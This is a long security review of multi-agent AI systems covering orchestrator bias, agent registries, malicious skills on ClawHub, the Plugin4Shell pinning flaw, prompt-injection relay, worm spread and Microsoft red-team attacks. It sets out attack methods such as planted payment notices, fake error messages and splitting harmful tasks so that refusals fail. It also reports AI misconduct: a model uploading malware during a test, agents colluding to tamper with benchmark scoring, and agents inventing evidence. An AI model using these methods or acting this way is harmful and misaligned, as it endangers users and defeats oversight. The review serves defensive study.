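A label can also affect whose advice an orchestrator follows after it has chosen its agents. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four helper agents, one with a risky goal. In one task, a tool for freeing disk space would delete more than the user wanted. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in 16 combinations of model and agent software.

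When another helper contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72% of cases on average. Swapping the labels that showed which helpers shared the orchestrator's model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models conform more to peers labelled as their own family. When the orchestrator had to consult all four helpers, a safer answer was available 84% of the time but decided the outcome only 25% of the time.

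The 72% covers only cases where another helper contradicted the risky advice. It doesn't measure actual damage, and the systems that followed risky advice most often tended to finish with the least harm. Every group also included a risky helper by design, so the results don't show how often an orchestrator would meet one.

Hiding the labels was the most consistent of three defences Mao and colleagues tried. An orchestrator could still verify identities by having ordinary software check signatures before giving its model the replies without names.

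### Fairer selection

An orchestrator could reduce the advantage of replying quickly by waiting until all replies arrive or a deadline passes, then shuffling the replies before its model reads them. For choosing among equivalent tools, Blankenstein and colleagues propose removing those that don't fit the request and then picking one of the rest at random. This greatly reduced bias in their tests, and models could still do most tasks.

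Random choice is riskier in an open registry, where one party can publish many cards. Suppose ten cards offer insurance reviews and the seller of policy A secretly controls seven of them. If the orchestrator picks three at random, the seller controls at least two of them 82% of the time and all three 29% of the time. The user needs a fair mix of independent owners, which giving each card an equal chance does not ensure.

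### Registry designs

The choice of registry determines which cards reach the orchestrator. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, found no design that works for every situation. The situations range from choosing among a fixed set of agents inside an application to searching the whole internet. The insurance user needs to search the whole internet, where trust is hardest to establish.

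| Design | How an agent gets listed | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published card | Its provider puts a file on its own website | The domain name system, the website's security and the provider's description of itself |
| Curated directory | The directory's operator accepts it | The operator's checks, its search ranking and its readiness to remove bad entries |
| Layered trust root | A registry that the root has approved accepts it | The root's choice of registries, each registry's identity checks and the search service's ranking |

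Self-publication needs no central operator, so nobody can keep a provider out or charge it for a listing. But an orchestrator has to know a provider's domain before it can fetch the card. Self-publication therefore suits a travel agent's software contacting a particular hotel chain, but is little help to someone looking for any good insurance reviewer.

A curated directory makes agents searchable and lets one operator exclude them, but it may involve less checking than "curated" suggests. The official MCP Registry, which lists tool servers, verifies that a publisher controls the name it uses, for example through its GitHub account or domain. This prevents one kind of impersonation but doesn't test the tool. A2A has no standard registry, so each directory can set its own rules. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) also describes company directories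 such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, where an organisation applies its own security policies. Other designs it covers are distributed and rely on signed records or decentralised identity.

Layered designs borrow from the domain name system, in which a central root delegates parts of the namespace to others. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed an early version that combined a directory with security certificates. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, divide the work among three layers:

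- The root keeps a list of approved registries and can revoke one that attackers have taken over.
- Each registry checks that an applicant controls the identifier it uses, then adds the registry's own suffix to form a unique name.
- Resolvers copy the registries' records, answer searches and leave out agents whose registration has expired or been revoked.

The user's agent can then choose how thoroughly to check a candidate. At the basic level, it verifies two certificates, one for the connection and one for the candidate's registered identity. At the next level, it also checks a public log, which would reveal a secret change to the candidate's registration. At the highest level, it checks that the certificate's key matches signed records in the domain name system.

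The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to find one, and handled more than 29,000 searches per second. These results show that the extra layers needn't make discovery slow, but they don't show whether the system keeps out dishonest agents.

The main objection to a root is that it brings back the common authority that open platforms lack. Its operator has to decide which registries to approve, and could revoke a registry it dislikes as well as a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues work mostly at the organisation that manages China's national internet domain, and providers in other countries might not accept a root run from there, or from any single country. A competing proposal that Jimenez and colleagues cite recommends publication through the existing domain name system, without central registries. That system also has a root, but it is used only to locate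 the provider's domain, and its operator doesn't have to judge which registries deserve trust.

None of the three designs checks whether an agent is good at its job or independent of the others. The seller of policy A could buy three domain names, register a reviewer under each and pass even the highest level of authentication with all three. The resolver would correctly return three verified identities, and the orchestrator could wrongly count them as three independent reviewers.

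## How harmful skills and tools spread through public registries

Three reviewer agents from separate, honest firms may all use the same popular skill from a public registry, such as one for comparing insurance policies. The skill's author could then steer all three recommendations without running an agent. A2A doesn't show the orchestrator which skills a remote agent uses, so the orchestrator couldn't use the protocol to find this shared dependency.

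### Instructions that an agent carries out

A skill contains written instructions that an AI agent reads and carries out, using whatever files, accounts and commands it can reach. In an ordinary software package, the computer runs the code, and the prose is documentation for people. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) analyses the skill format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and that several dozen products have since adopted. The format requires only one file, which holds a name, a short description and instructions in everyday language. A skill's author can also add scripts and reference documents.

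An agent loads a skill in three stages.

1. At startup, it copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any request.
2. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions.
3. As it follows them, it opens further files or runs scripts. The model sees a script's output but not its code.

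A hostile description can therefore affect an agent that never uses the skill, and a script can do something other than what it reports. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the second risk with a skill for making GIF images. Its script returned normal-looking output to the agent while downloading and running ransomware that encrypted the user's files.

Users approve a skill once, often based on its description. The approval covers everything the agent can do, lasts into later sessions and still applies after the author changes the skill. An author can declare a shorter list of permitted tools, but the standard doesn't require agent software to enforce it. Claude Code applies the list, but Anthropic's kit for building custom agents doesn't.

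OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, launched in 2023, had a stricter design than skills. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and had to pass a review before publication. Few developers or users adopted them, partly because writing one required programming, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Anyone who can write instructions can write a skill, which helps explain both the format's popularity and its appeal to attackers.

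### From publication to later sessions

In early 2026, the author of a hypothetical harmful skill called "policy compare" would have needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish it on ClawHub, the main registry for OpenClaw skills.

The author could then use automated accounts to download the skill repeatedly and leave good reviews, a tactic that the security firm Mitiga has observed, according to Li and colleagues. Matching the description to common questions about insurance would also help, as it does when agents choose among tools.

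A malicious skill might do its damage during installation, before anyone uses it for its stated purpose. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub repositories. In 607 of them (86%), the user or agent first had to install a fake prerequisite, which was usually malware. An agent can treat an unexpected download as a routine part of set-up, whereas a person might hesitate.

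The skill can also alter files that the agent reads at the start of every session. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), from the file-scanning service VirusTotal, describes skills that change what an agent does the next time it starts. One skill that Guo and colleagues examined added a command to Claude Code's settings, so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code even if the user never opened the skill again. *Weaponizing autonomy*, an article from the security vendor ThreatDown, warns that instructions a skill puts in an agent's memory file can remain after the skill is removed. A planted line saying that the user prefers insurer A would look like any other note in that file.

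### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign, ClawHavoc, on 1 February. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koi first counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. According to Li and colleagues, by 5 February the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677.

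The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and they inflated download counts and ratings. One malicious skill reached the top of its category. On Mac and Windows computers, the skills installed programs that stole access keys for AI services, login keys for remote machines, passwords saved in browsers and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

The number of packages makes the campaign look more varied than it was. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub's history, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. Uploading another copy under a new name takes an attacker almost no effort. The counts also cover only packages, so they don't measure how many people lost passwords or money.

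When the security company Snyk published its survey as a technical report on 5 February (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), 8 of the 76 malicious skills it had confirmed were still available on ClawHub. ClawHub then began working with VirusTotal. According to the vendor Penligent, the process takes a digital fingerprint of each new skill, scans it, blocks it if the verdict is malicious, and rescans active skills daily.

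Most of the malicious skills eventually disappeared. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 in a copy of the registry from 20 April. By 15 July, they could identify only 23 of these through ClawHub's public records, which labelled 19 as malicious and four as suspicious.

### How common malicious skills are

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 20%. The table shows how many skills each team called malicious and excludes those it only flagged for further checks. The figures for Liu and colleagues come from *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

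| Team | Where and when | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, relayed by Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub and the top 100 on skills.sh, early February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, 2026 | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
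| Liu and colleagues | Two platforms | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The 20% figure probably combines numbers from different dates. Ou and colleagues trace it to a March 2026 statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted more than 800 malicious skills, roughly a fifth of ClawHub. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, which fits early February. But according to reporting that Zhao and colleagues cite, Koi's count passed 800 only as the registry grew beyond 10,700, which makes the share about 8%. According to the reconstruction in *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), ClawHub had 33,399 listings by 20 March, and the same 824 skills would have made up 2.5% of them.

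Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills complicates this explanation. If all of them had been among the roughly 4,000 skills on ClawHub in early February, they would have made up nearly 30%. Snyk found critical security issues of any kind in only 534 skills at about that time, so the two firms probably counted different things, such as copies or later uploads. Malicious skills may well have made up a tenth or more of ClawHub for a few days, but that is weak evidence about the registry in April.

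Many more skills are vulnerable than malicious. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. Snyk found at least one security issue in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills it examined, or 37%. Many of these skills merely handled passwords carelessly or read web pages that could contain a prompt injection. Later papers sometimes confuse vulnerable skills with malicious ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, write that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads, although Snyk had confirmed 76.

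Malicious skills are also more common in some registries than in others. ClawHub supplied less than a quarter of the skills that Wang and colleagues collected, but more than half of those they confirmed as malicious (230 of 400). A few attackers can account for most of a registry's malicious skills. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills in the April copy of ClawHub, and without those accounts the malicious share would have been about 0.1%.

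All the confirmed counts may be too low, because people usually check only what a scanner has flagged. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 2,473 candidates, and Wang's team reviewed 620. Nobody looked closely at the rest, which could include malicious skills that the scanners missed. Snyk's researchers didn't have time to review all the skills they had flagged.

These percentages do not measure a user's chance of installing malware, which also depends on how often each skill is downloaded. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills had received 47% of all downloads by June 2026. A malicious skill at the top of the rankings does more harm than many that nobody installs.

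### What scanners catch

ClawHub shows verdicts from three scanners: a language model, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, and VirusTotal. In June 2026, all three had covered 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these (39%), but all three flagged only 446 (0.7%). Estimates of the share of bad skills therefore depend heavily on how many scanners must agree. Most warnings were also mild. The language model rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

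Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Of the skills the reviewers thought deserved further review, the language model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. The sample came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so the rates may differ across the whole registry. Skills that deserve further review are also a broader category than malicious skills.

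Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those that misbehaved when an agent ran them. The most sensitive scanner, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 22% of the malicious ones. It caught about 88% of the 703 malicious skills that came from ClawHub. Most of those came from a few campaigns that used conventional malware, which antivirus engines are built to recognise.

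A scanner's false alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in this test, Sentry's scanner would catch 98 of them but also flag about 2,300 harmless skills, so only 4% of its warnings would be right. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose nearly a quarter of its harmless skills. Reviewing every flagged skill by hand would require a large staff.

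Harmful written instructions are harder to detect than harmful code. A skill for insurance reviewers could tell the agent to present insurer A favourably, without running a script or stealing data. Guo's team calls this content manipulation. Sentry's scanner caught more than 91% of such skills, but Tencent's and Cisco's scanners, which both use language models, caught only 36% and 32%. Legitimate skills also tell agents what to emphasise, so a scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the advertised task.

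Another approach is to run a skill in a sealed environment and watch what it does. Zenity (2026), which offers such a service, claimed at a product launch that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries that file-only scanners missed. The reasoning behind the vendor's claim is sound, but a test run reveals only what happens during the test, and Wang and colleagues point out that some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

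### Changes after approval

A review can be accurate when it is done and still fail to protect anyone a week later. The security firm AIR set out to show this in June 2026, and *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs what the firm did.

AIR wrote a skill and described it as a way to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, Google's design tool. Its instructions told the agent to treat the tool's online documentation as authoritative and to handle any installation without bothering the user, as a legitimate guide to a new tool might. But the documentation link led to a lookalike site that AIR controlled. The maintainers of an open-source collection reviewed and accepted the skill, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR changed the page behind the link.

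A fake AI agent skill passed every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to Constantin (2026). The new page then made agents collect the user's email address and do nothing else, The Hacker News (2026) reports. Hoppe traced the submission, the review and the file on GitHub, where the file was still available in September. The estimate that the skill reached about 26,000 agents is AIR's own, and the firm sells security products.

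The skill's own files contained nothing malicious for the scanners to find. Li and colleagues cite another AIR survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, or 12%, referred agents to outside instructions that AIR considered untrusted. Most of those instructions may be ordinary documentation, but whoever controls them can change what the agent does without editing the skill. Code that a skill downloads carries the same risk. In January 2026, the firm SafeDep showed that a script requesting the latest version of another package could pass review and then run malware that the attacker later released in that package.

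### Pinned versions that nobody checked

Pinning is meant to prevent silent changes. The registry records a fingerprint of the approved version, and the agent should install only that version. In Git, the system most developers use to store code, this fingerprint is a 40-character string calculated from the project's contents and history.

On 17 September 2026, three AIR researchers disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pinned plugins. These coding agents asked Git for the approved fingerprint but never checked that the files they received matched it. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use the fingerprint as the name of a branch, a separate line of work within a project. The agent would then fetch the code on that branch, while the pin still appeared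 to work.

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that with automatic updates on, the replacement needed no click from the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, GitHub Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

AIR had a commercial interest in this finding too, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. An attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, so the danger came from a dishonest owner or a stolen account, which are the cases where users most need a pin to work. The remedy is to recalculate the fingerprint after the download and refuse anything that doesn't match.

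### Harm from harmless-looking parts

An attacker can split a malicious skill into parts that each look harmless. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require a "backup" after each edit. The backup script uploads the file to an outside server. The instruction seems sensible, and many legitimate scripts upload data, so only someone who reads both parts and notices where the file goes can detect the theft.

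The parts of a harmful behavior could also be split across separate skills. One skill might save summaries of the user's documents in a shared folder, while another copies that folder to a server every night. Each does what its description says, but an insurance customer who installed both could send medical details to a stranger. One attacker might have published both skills under different names, or two honest authors might have published them independently.

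A registry can't test every combination of skills in advance. The 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026 form about 2.1 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. A user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, so checking combinations is more practical on the user's own machine. The agent's software could, for example, track which data came from private documents and ask the user before any skill sends it elsewhere.

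### Tool directories and AI-written servers

MCP tools reach users by similar routes. An MCP server declares each tool and the inputs it accepts in a fixed format, so an agent's software can check more than it can with a skill written in free prose. But Li and colleagues note that people typically install servers straight from code repositories with no required review, and that some servers run on the user's machine with the user's access. An operator can also change a tool after users have approved it. The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls a name, but that would prevent neither problem.

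AI systems now write many of these servers, so people can publish them faster than reviewers can read them. Reid and colleagues cite a steep rise in the share written by AI, but this isn't evidence of malice, since honest developers use AI too. AI-written code also sometimes refers to packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone's software to download it. Li and colleagues cite cases in which attackers had done this with package names that appeared in skills.

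An AI agent can also publish malware itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Rules that assume a human publisher, such as a minimum account age, may do little to stop an agent with access to an established account.

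### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Known malware and openly dangerous commands | Subtle instructions, and pages that change later |
| Signing | Impostors, and copies that someone has altered | A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key |
| Pinning, with the fingerprint checked | Silent changes to the skill's own files | Harm in the approved version or on linked pages |
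| Sandboxing | Access to files and networks outside the sandbox | Misuse of the access that the skill needs |
| Takedown | New installations from that listing | Installed copies and copies on other sites |

Signing would have made ClawHavoc's lookalike names less convincing if the registry had also checked who owned each key. According to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. At least one curated registry, however, scans and signs skills before distributing them. As with agent cards, dishonest publishers can sign too. AIR could have signed its own skill, and the owner of a Plugin4Shell repository could have signed the replacement code.

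Pinning requires a new approval for every update, and users who face frequent requests may approve them without reading, as many already do with coding agents. Li and colleagues suggest asking again only when a change is large enough to affect what the skill does, but someone would have to decide what counts as large. Such a rule would not have stopped AIR's attack, because the skill's own files never changed.

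A sandbox is the best protection against unknown malware because it limits damage even when nobody has recognised a skill as malicious. It would have limited the GIF skill's ransomware to encrypting files inside the sandbox. Deciding what a sandbox should allow is difficult. In February 2026, Mitiga published a supposed testing tool that needed to read a developer's code. The tool then sent the whole project to an outside server. Blocking unknown destinations would have stopped the transfer, but skills don't have to declare which servers they need. A sandbox also wouldn't prevent a skill from making a reviewer favour insurer A, because writing a recommendation is the reviewer's job.

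Even a fast takedown can come too late to stop a malicious skill from spreading. In July 2026, a malicious skill on the registry skills.sh recorded more than 1.7 million installations, according to Zenity research cited by Li and colleagues. That figure may be too high, since the attackers also manipulated rankings. The hosting platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of a warning, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines. The skill format has no way to signal to installed copies that a registry has withdrawn the skill. Users who hear of a takedown therefore have to delete the skill themselves, check the agent's memory and settings files, and replace any passwords or keys that the agent could read.

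## How instructions and authority pass from one agent to another

Text from a source an agent never visited can harm it, because agents pass on what they read. One agent may relay, summarise or store an attacker's words, and other agents then receive them from a sender they trust. Attacks often combine this relaying with a gain in authority, which occurs when an agent that lacks permission for an action passes the request to one that has it.

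### From a web page to a payment

Suppose the user asks the assistant to buy the better policy and gives its orchestrator access to a payment wallet. An attacker plants a notice on an insurance comparison site with instructions for customers to pay a deposit into a certain account to hold the price of policy A.

| Step | What happens | Why it looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewer 1 opens the site to check premiums | The task requires current prices |
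| 2 | Reviewer 1 reports that A is cheaper and that a deposit is due today | The report matches the page |
| 3 | The orchestrator adds the deposit to its plan | The information came from a reviewer it had chosen |
| 4 | The orchestrator pays from the user's wallet | The user allowed it to pay for insurance |

Reviewer 1 is honest, and the attacker never contacted the orchestrator. The payment service receives a valid request from an authorised agent. Only someone who could trace the instruction back to a public web page would see the problem. Yang and colleagues describe tests with the same structure, in which outside content passed through trusted agents to one that could run code or send email.

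The orchestrator in this example is a "confused deputy", which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines as a party that holds a privilege and uses it because of a request from someone who doesn't. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote it. Reid and colleagues say that agents built on language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent without permission may also be able to start a new agent that has it.

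Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested such attacks on three open-source systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across the models tested. Earlier kinds of prompt injection almost never did. The new attack imitated the status reports and error messages that an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. In one example, a file produced a false error stating that the system had to run the file to read it. The file-reading agent relayed the error, and the orchestrator told another agent to run the file.

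One agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that it was a dangerous example that should not be executed, and a third agent executed it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the wider problem "authority drift". By the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it has become broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the permission the user granted. In the insurance example, the user wanted one purchase from one of two insurers, but the wallet would pay anyone.

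### A simple model of spread

The planted notice needed to reach only one agent that could pay. Other attacks tell every agent that reads them to pass them on, and researchers call these worms. A formula from the study of epidemics gives a first estimate of whether a worm will spread:

new compromises per agent = contacts × chance of success

If each compromised agent has four contacts and a 30% chance of compromising each one, it compromises 1.2 others on average, and the attack grows to about 32 agents after ten rounds. At 15%, it compromises only 0.6 others on average, and the attack dies out after reaching about 2.5 agents on average, counting the first. With four contacts per agent, a defence therefore has to keep the success rate below 25% rather than stop every attempt.

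These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start. Even at an average of 1.2, an attack that begins with one agent has about a 60% chance of dying out, so one failed test attack is weak evidence that a network is safe.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, applied the formula to OpenClaw agents on a closed test network. They ran 2,250 trials with five models. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the harmful instructions in its configuration file, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. The success rate was 84% with Minimax-M2.5 and 40% with Kimi-K2.5. If each agent has five contacts per interaction cycle, these rates give 4.2 and 2.0 new compromises per compromised agent in each cycle.

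Repeated attempts account for much of this. The attack could try each target up to three times, and only 22% of first attempts against Kimi succeeded. With five contacts, limiting the attack to one attempt per target would reduce the figure from 2.0 to 1.1, barely enough for growth.

Blocking an agent from carrying out harmful instructions doesn't necessarily stop it from passing them on. Agents running on Kimi carried out the instructions after a restart in 48% of trials but passed them on in 55%, so some agents spread the attack without visible harm to themselves.

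### Shared memory and uneven connections

The formula treats spread as a series of separate messages. But when agents share a memory, one poisoned note can reach every agent that reads it, including agents that join long after the attacker has gone. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites work in which attackers planted text in memory and later used it to steal data.

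Text can also change as agents pass it on. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, when agents had to write out the instructions themselves, the wording became vaguer and less authoritative, and the attack lasted an average of 3.0 handoffs out of a maximum of five. The average was 4.1 when agents shared a web address and 4.8 when they recommended a malicious skill, since neither method depended on a model's wording.

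The average number of contacts can be badly misleading when connections are uneven. Suppose 90 agents have two contacts each and 10 agents have 22 each. The average is four, so at a 15% success rate the formula predicts that the attack will die out. But messages reach well-connected agents more often. If the connections are otherwise random, an agent at the end of a randomly chosen connection has 13 contacts on average. One of these sent the attack, which leaves 12 to target. At a 15% success rate, each compromised agent then compromises 1.8 others on average, and the attack grows. For this reason, some models cited in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) calculate the threshold from the full pattern of who interacts with whom.

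Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how much an attacker's position matters. They simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs, with each pair trying to choose the same word from two options. The agents' choices followed patterns extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All the agents started out agreeing on one word. The researchers then replaced some of them with agents that always said the other word, and looked for the smallest share needed to convert the whole population in at least half the runs. The table gives the median share.

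| Position of the stubborn agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the very uneven network, an attacker who targeted the best-connected agents needed to control about one-sixth as many as an attacker who picked agents at random. An orchestrator, or a reviewer that thousands of assistants consult, would be similarly well connected.

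The best-connected agents were the easiest to exploit with all four models, but other effects of network shape varied. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, stubborn agents placed at random converted sparse networks more easily than a population in which anyone could meet anyone. With Llama, the reverse was true when the population started with the word Llama naturally preferred. Because the game rewards agreement and neither word is correct, the results show how a habit can change, but not how readily agents would accept a false claim or an instruction to pay.

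Harmful plans can also spread between agents without an outside attacker. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files as they worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. This resulted in a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

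### Microsoft's attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents ran continuously, each acting for a person. Their models ranged from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, paid one another and traded goods. The platform limited tool use, enforced a 30-minute gap between posts and restricted agents with poor ratings. The agents had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

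The first attack was a worm. The researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, that told it to send back its principal's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' principals paid for.

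In the second attack, the researchers manipulated a trusted agent into posting a false accusation against another agent and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

In the third attack, the researchers controlled three fake auditors. All three contacted each target, and each said the other two could confirm the audit. Many targets complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with summaries of its private conversations with five other agents. Another added text from the researchers to its standing instructions. Some agents refused, including one that said several senders making the same claim did not prove they had authority.

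In the fourth attack, the researchers asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for another and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which didn't mention who had asked for the information. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact.

Microsoft Research states that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these failures. That is true of each failure as a whole, but testing one agent could reveal part of it.

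| Attack | What a test of one agent could show | What requires other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Whether it gives wallet data to a stranger | The spread and the loop |
| False accusation | Whether it repeats an unsupported claim | The growing pile of invented evidence |
| Fake auditors | Whether three scripted messages persuade it | The appearance of three separate sources |
| Questionnaire | Whether it discloses medical details to a peer | The loss of the original requester's name |

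The fake auditors are the closest match to the insurance user's problem, since one party posed as three that agreed. The researchers didn't compare the effect of three messages with that of one, so we can't tell how much the apparent agreement mattered. They describe individual cases without overall success rates, so the tests show that these failures can happen but not how often. One company also ran the whole platform, whereas agents on an open platform would have fewer common rules.

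A few agents also became more cautious without specific instructions. After the attacks prompted discussion on the forum, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later used its language to refuse attacks that had previously worked. This defence spread through the same connections as the worm, but an attacker could presumably use them to spread a false security warning.

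### Which attacks need several agents

An attack on a multi-agent system might work just as well on a single agent. Suppose one agent both reads the comparison site and controls the wallet. If that agent pays the deposit as often as the full team does, the handoffs between agents didn't contribute to the failure. If it pays less often, the handoffs made the failure more likely. Yang and colleagues distinguish both cases from failures that appear only when several agents' contributions combine, and from failures that are impossible with one agent, such as secret collusion.

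Researchers seldom make this comparison. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 security evaluations, some of which belong to both of the following groups. Twenty-one studied a failure with a single-agent equivalent, but only six of these tested a single agent. Thirty-six studied failures with no meaningful single-agent equivalent, and 12 of these varied the relevant relationship between agents, for example by removing a communication link. The remaining evaluations show that attacks succeeded, but not whether interaction between the agents caused them to succeed.

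*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 attack studies that had released code or data and found that most of the evidence came from single-agent settings. Results from different studies can't replace a direct comparison between single-agent and multi-agent systems, because the attacks, models and definitions of success differ. Triedman and colleagues compared their attack with older injections on the same multi-agent systems. This shows that the new attack was more effective, but not how much of its success depended on having several agents.

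*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which a single agent and several kinds of team received the same harmful requests. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

| Design | Browser tasks (100) | Coding tasks (160) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator directing one agent, one action at a time | 3% | 25.0% |
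| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38% | 25.6% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% |

On browser tasks, the single agent refused 75% of harmful requests at the planning stage, while the team with four specialists refused 45%. The orchestrator divided harmful requests into clicks and form entries, so each specialist received only a part that looked harmless. But adding agents didn't always increase the risk. Directing one agent step by step was the safest of these designs for browser tasks, though it was among the least safe for coding.

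The user was the attacker in these tests, so they measure how dividing a task weakens refusals, not how planted text spreads. Hagag and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, and found that teams were more vulnerable than single agents in most set-ups.

The comparison would help the insurance user identify what to fix. If a single agent would also have paid the deposit, the main fault is the unrestricted wallet. If only the team would have paid, the fault is that the reviewer's report obscured the source of the request.

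### Narrow permissions, origin labels and quarantine

The most direct defence is to limit what a confused deputy can do. The user could allow the orchestrator to spend at most $800, only with insurer A or B, and only until midnight. *AGENTCAP* (2026) extends this idea to chains of agents, where an agent can pass on part of its permission but never widen it. The orchestrator could let a payment agent spend $620 with insurer A within ten minutes, but it could not authorise $900 or a payment to any insurer other than A or B. Each agent signs what it passes on, and the system checks every link in the chain again before each action, including whether anyone has withdrawn a permission. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise requires a cryptographic trail from every agent's authority back to a person who granted it.

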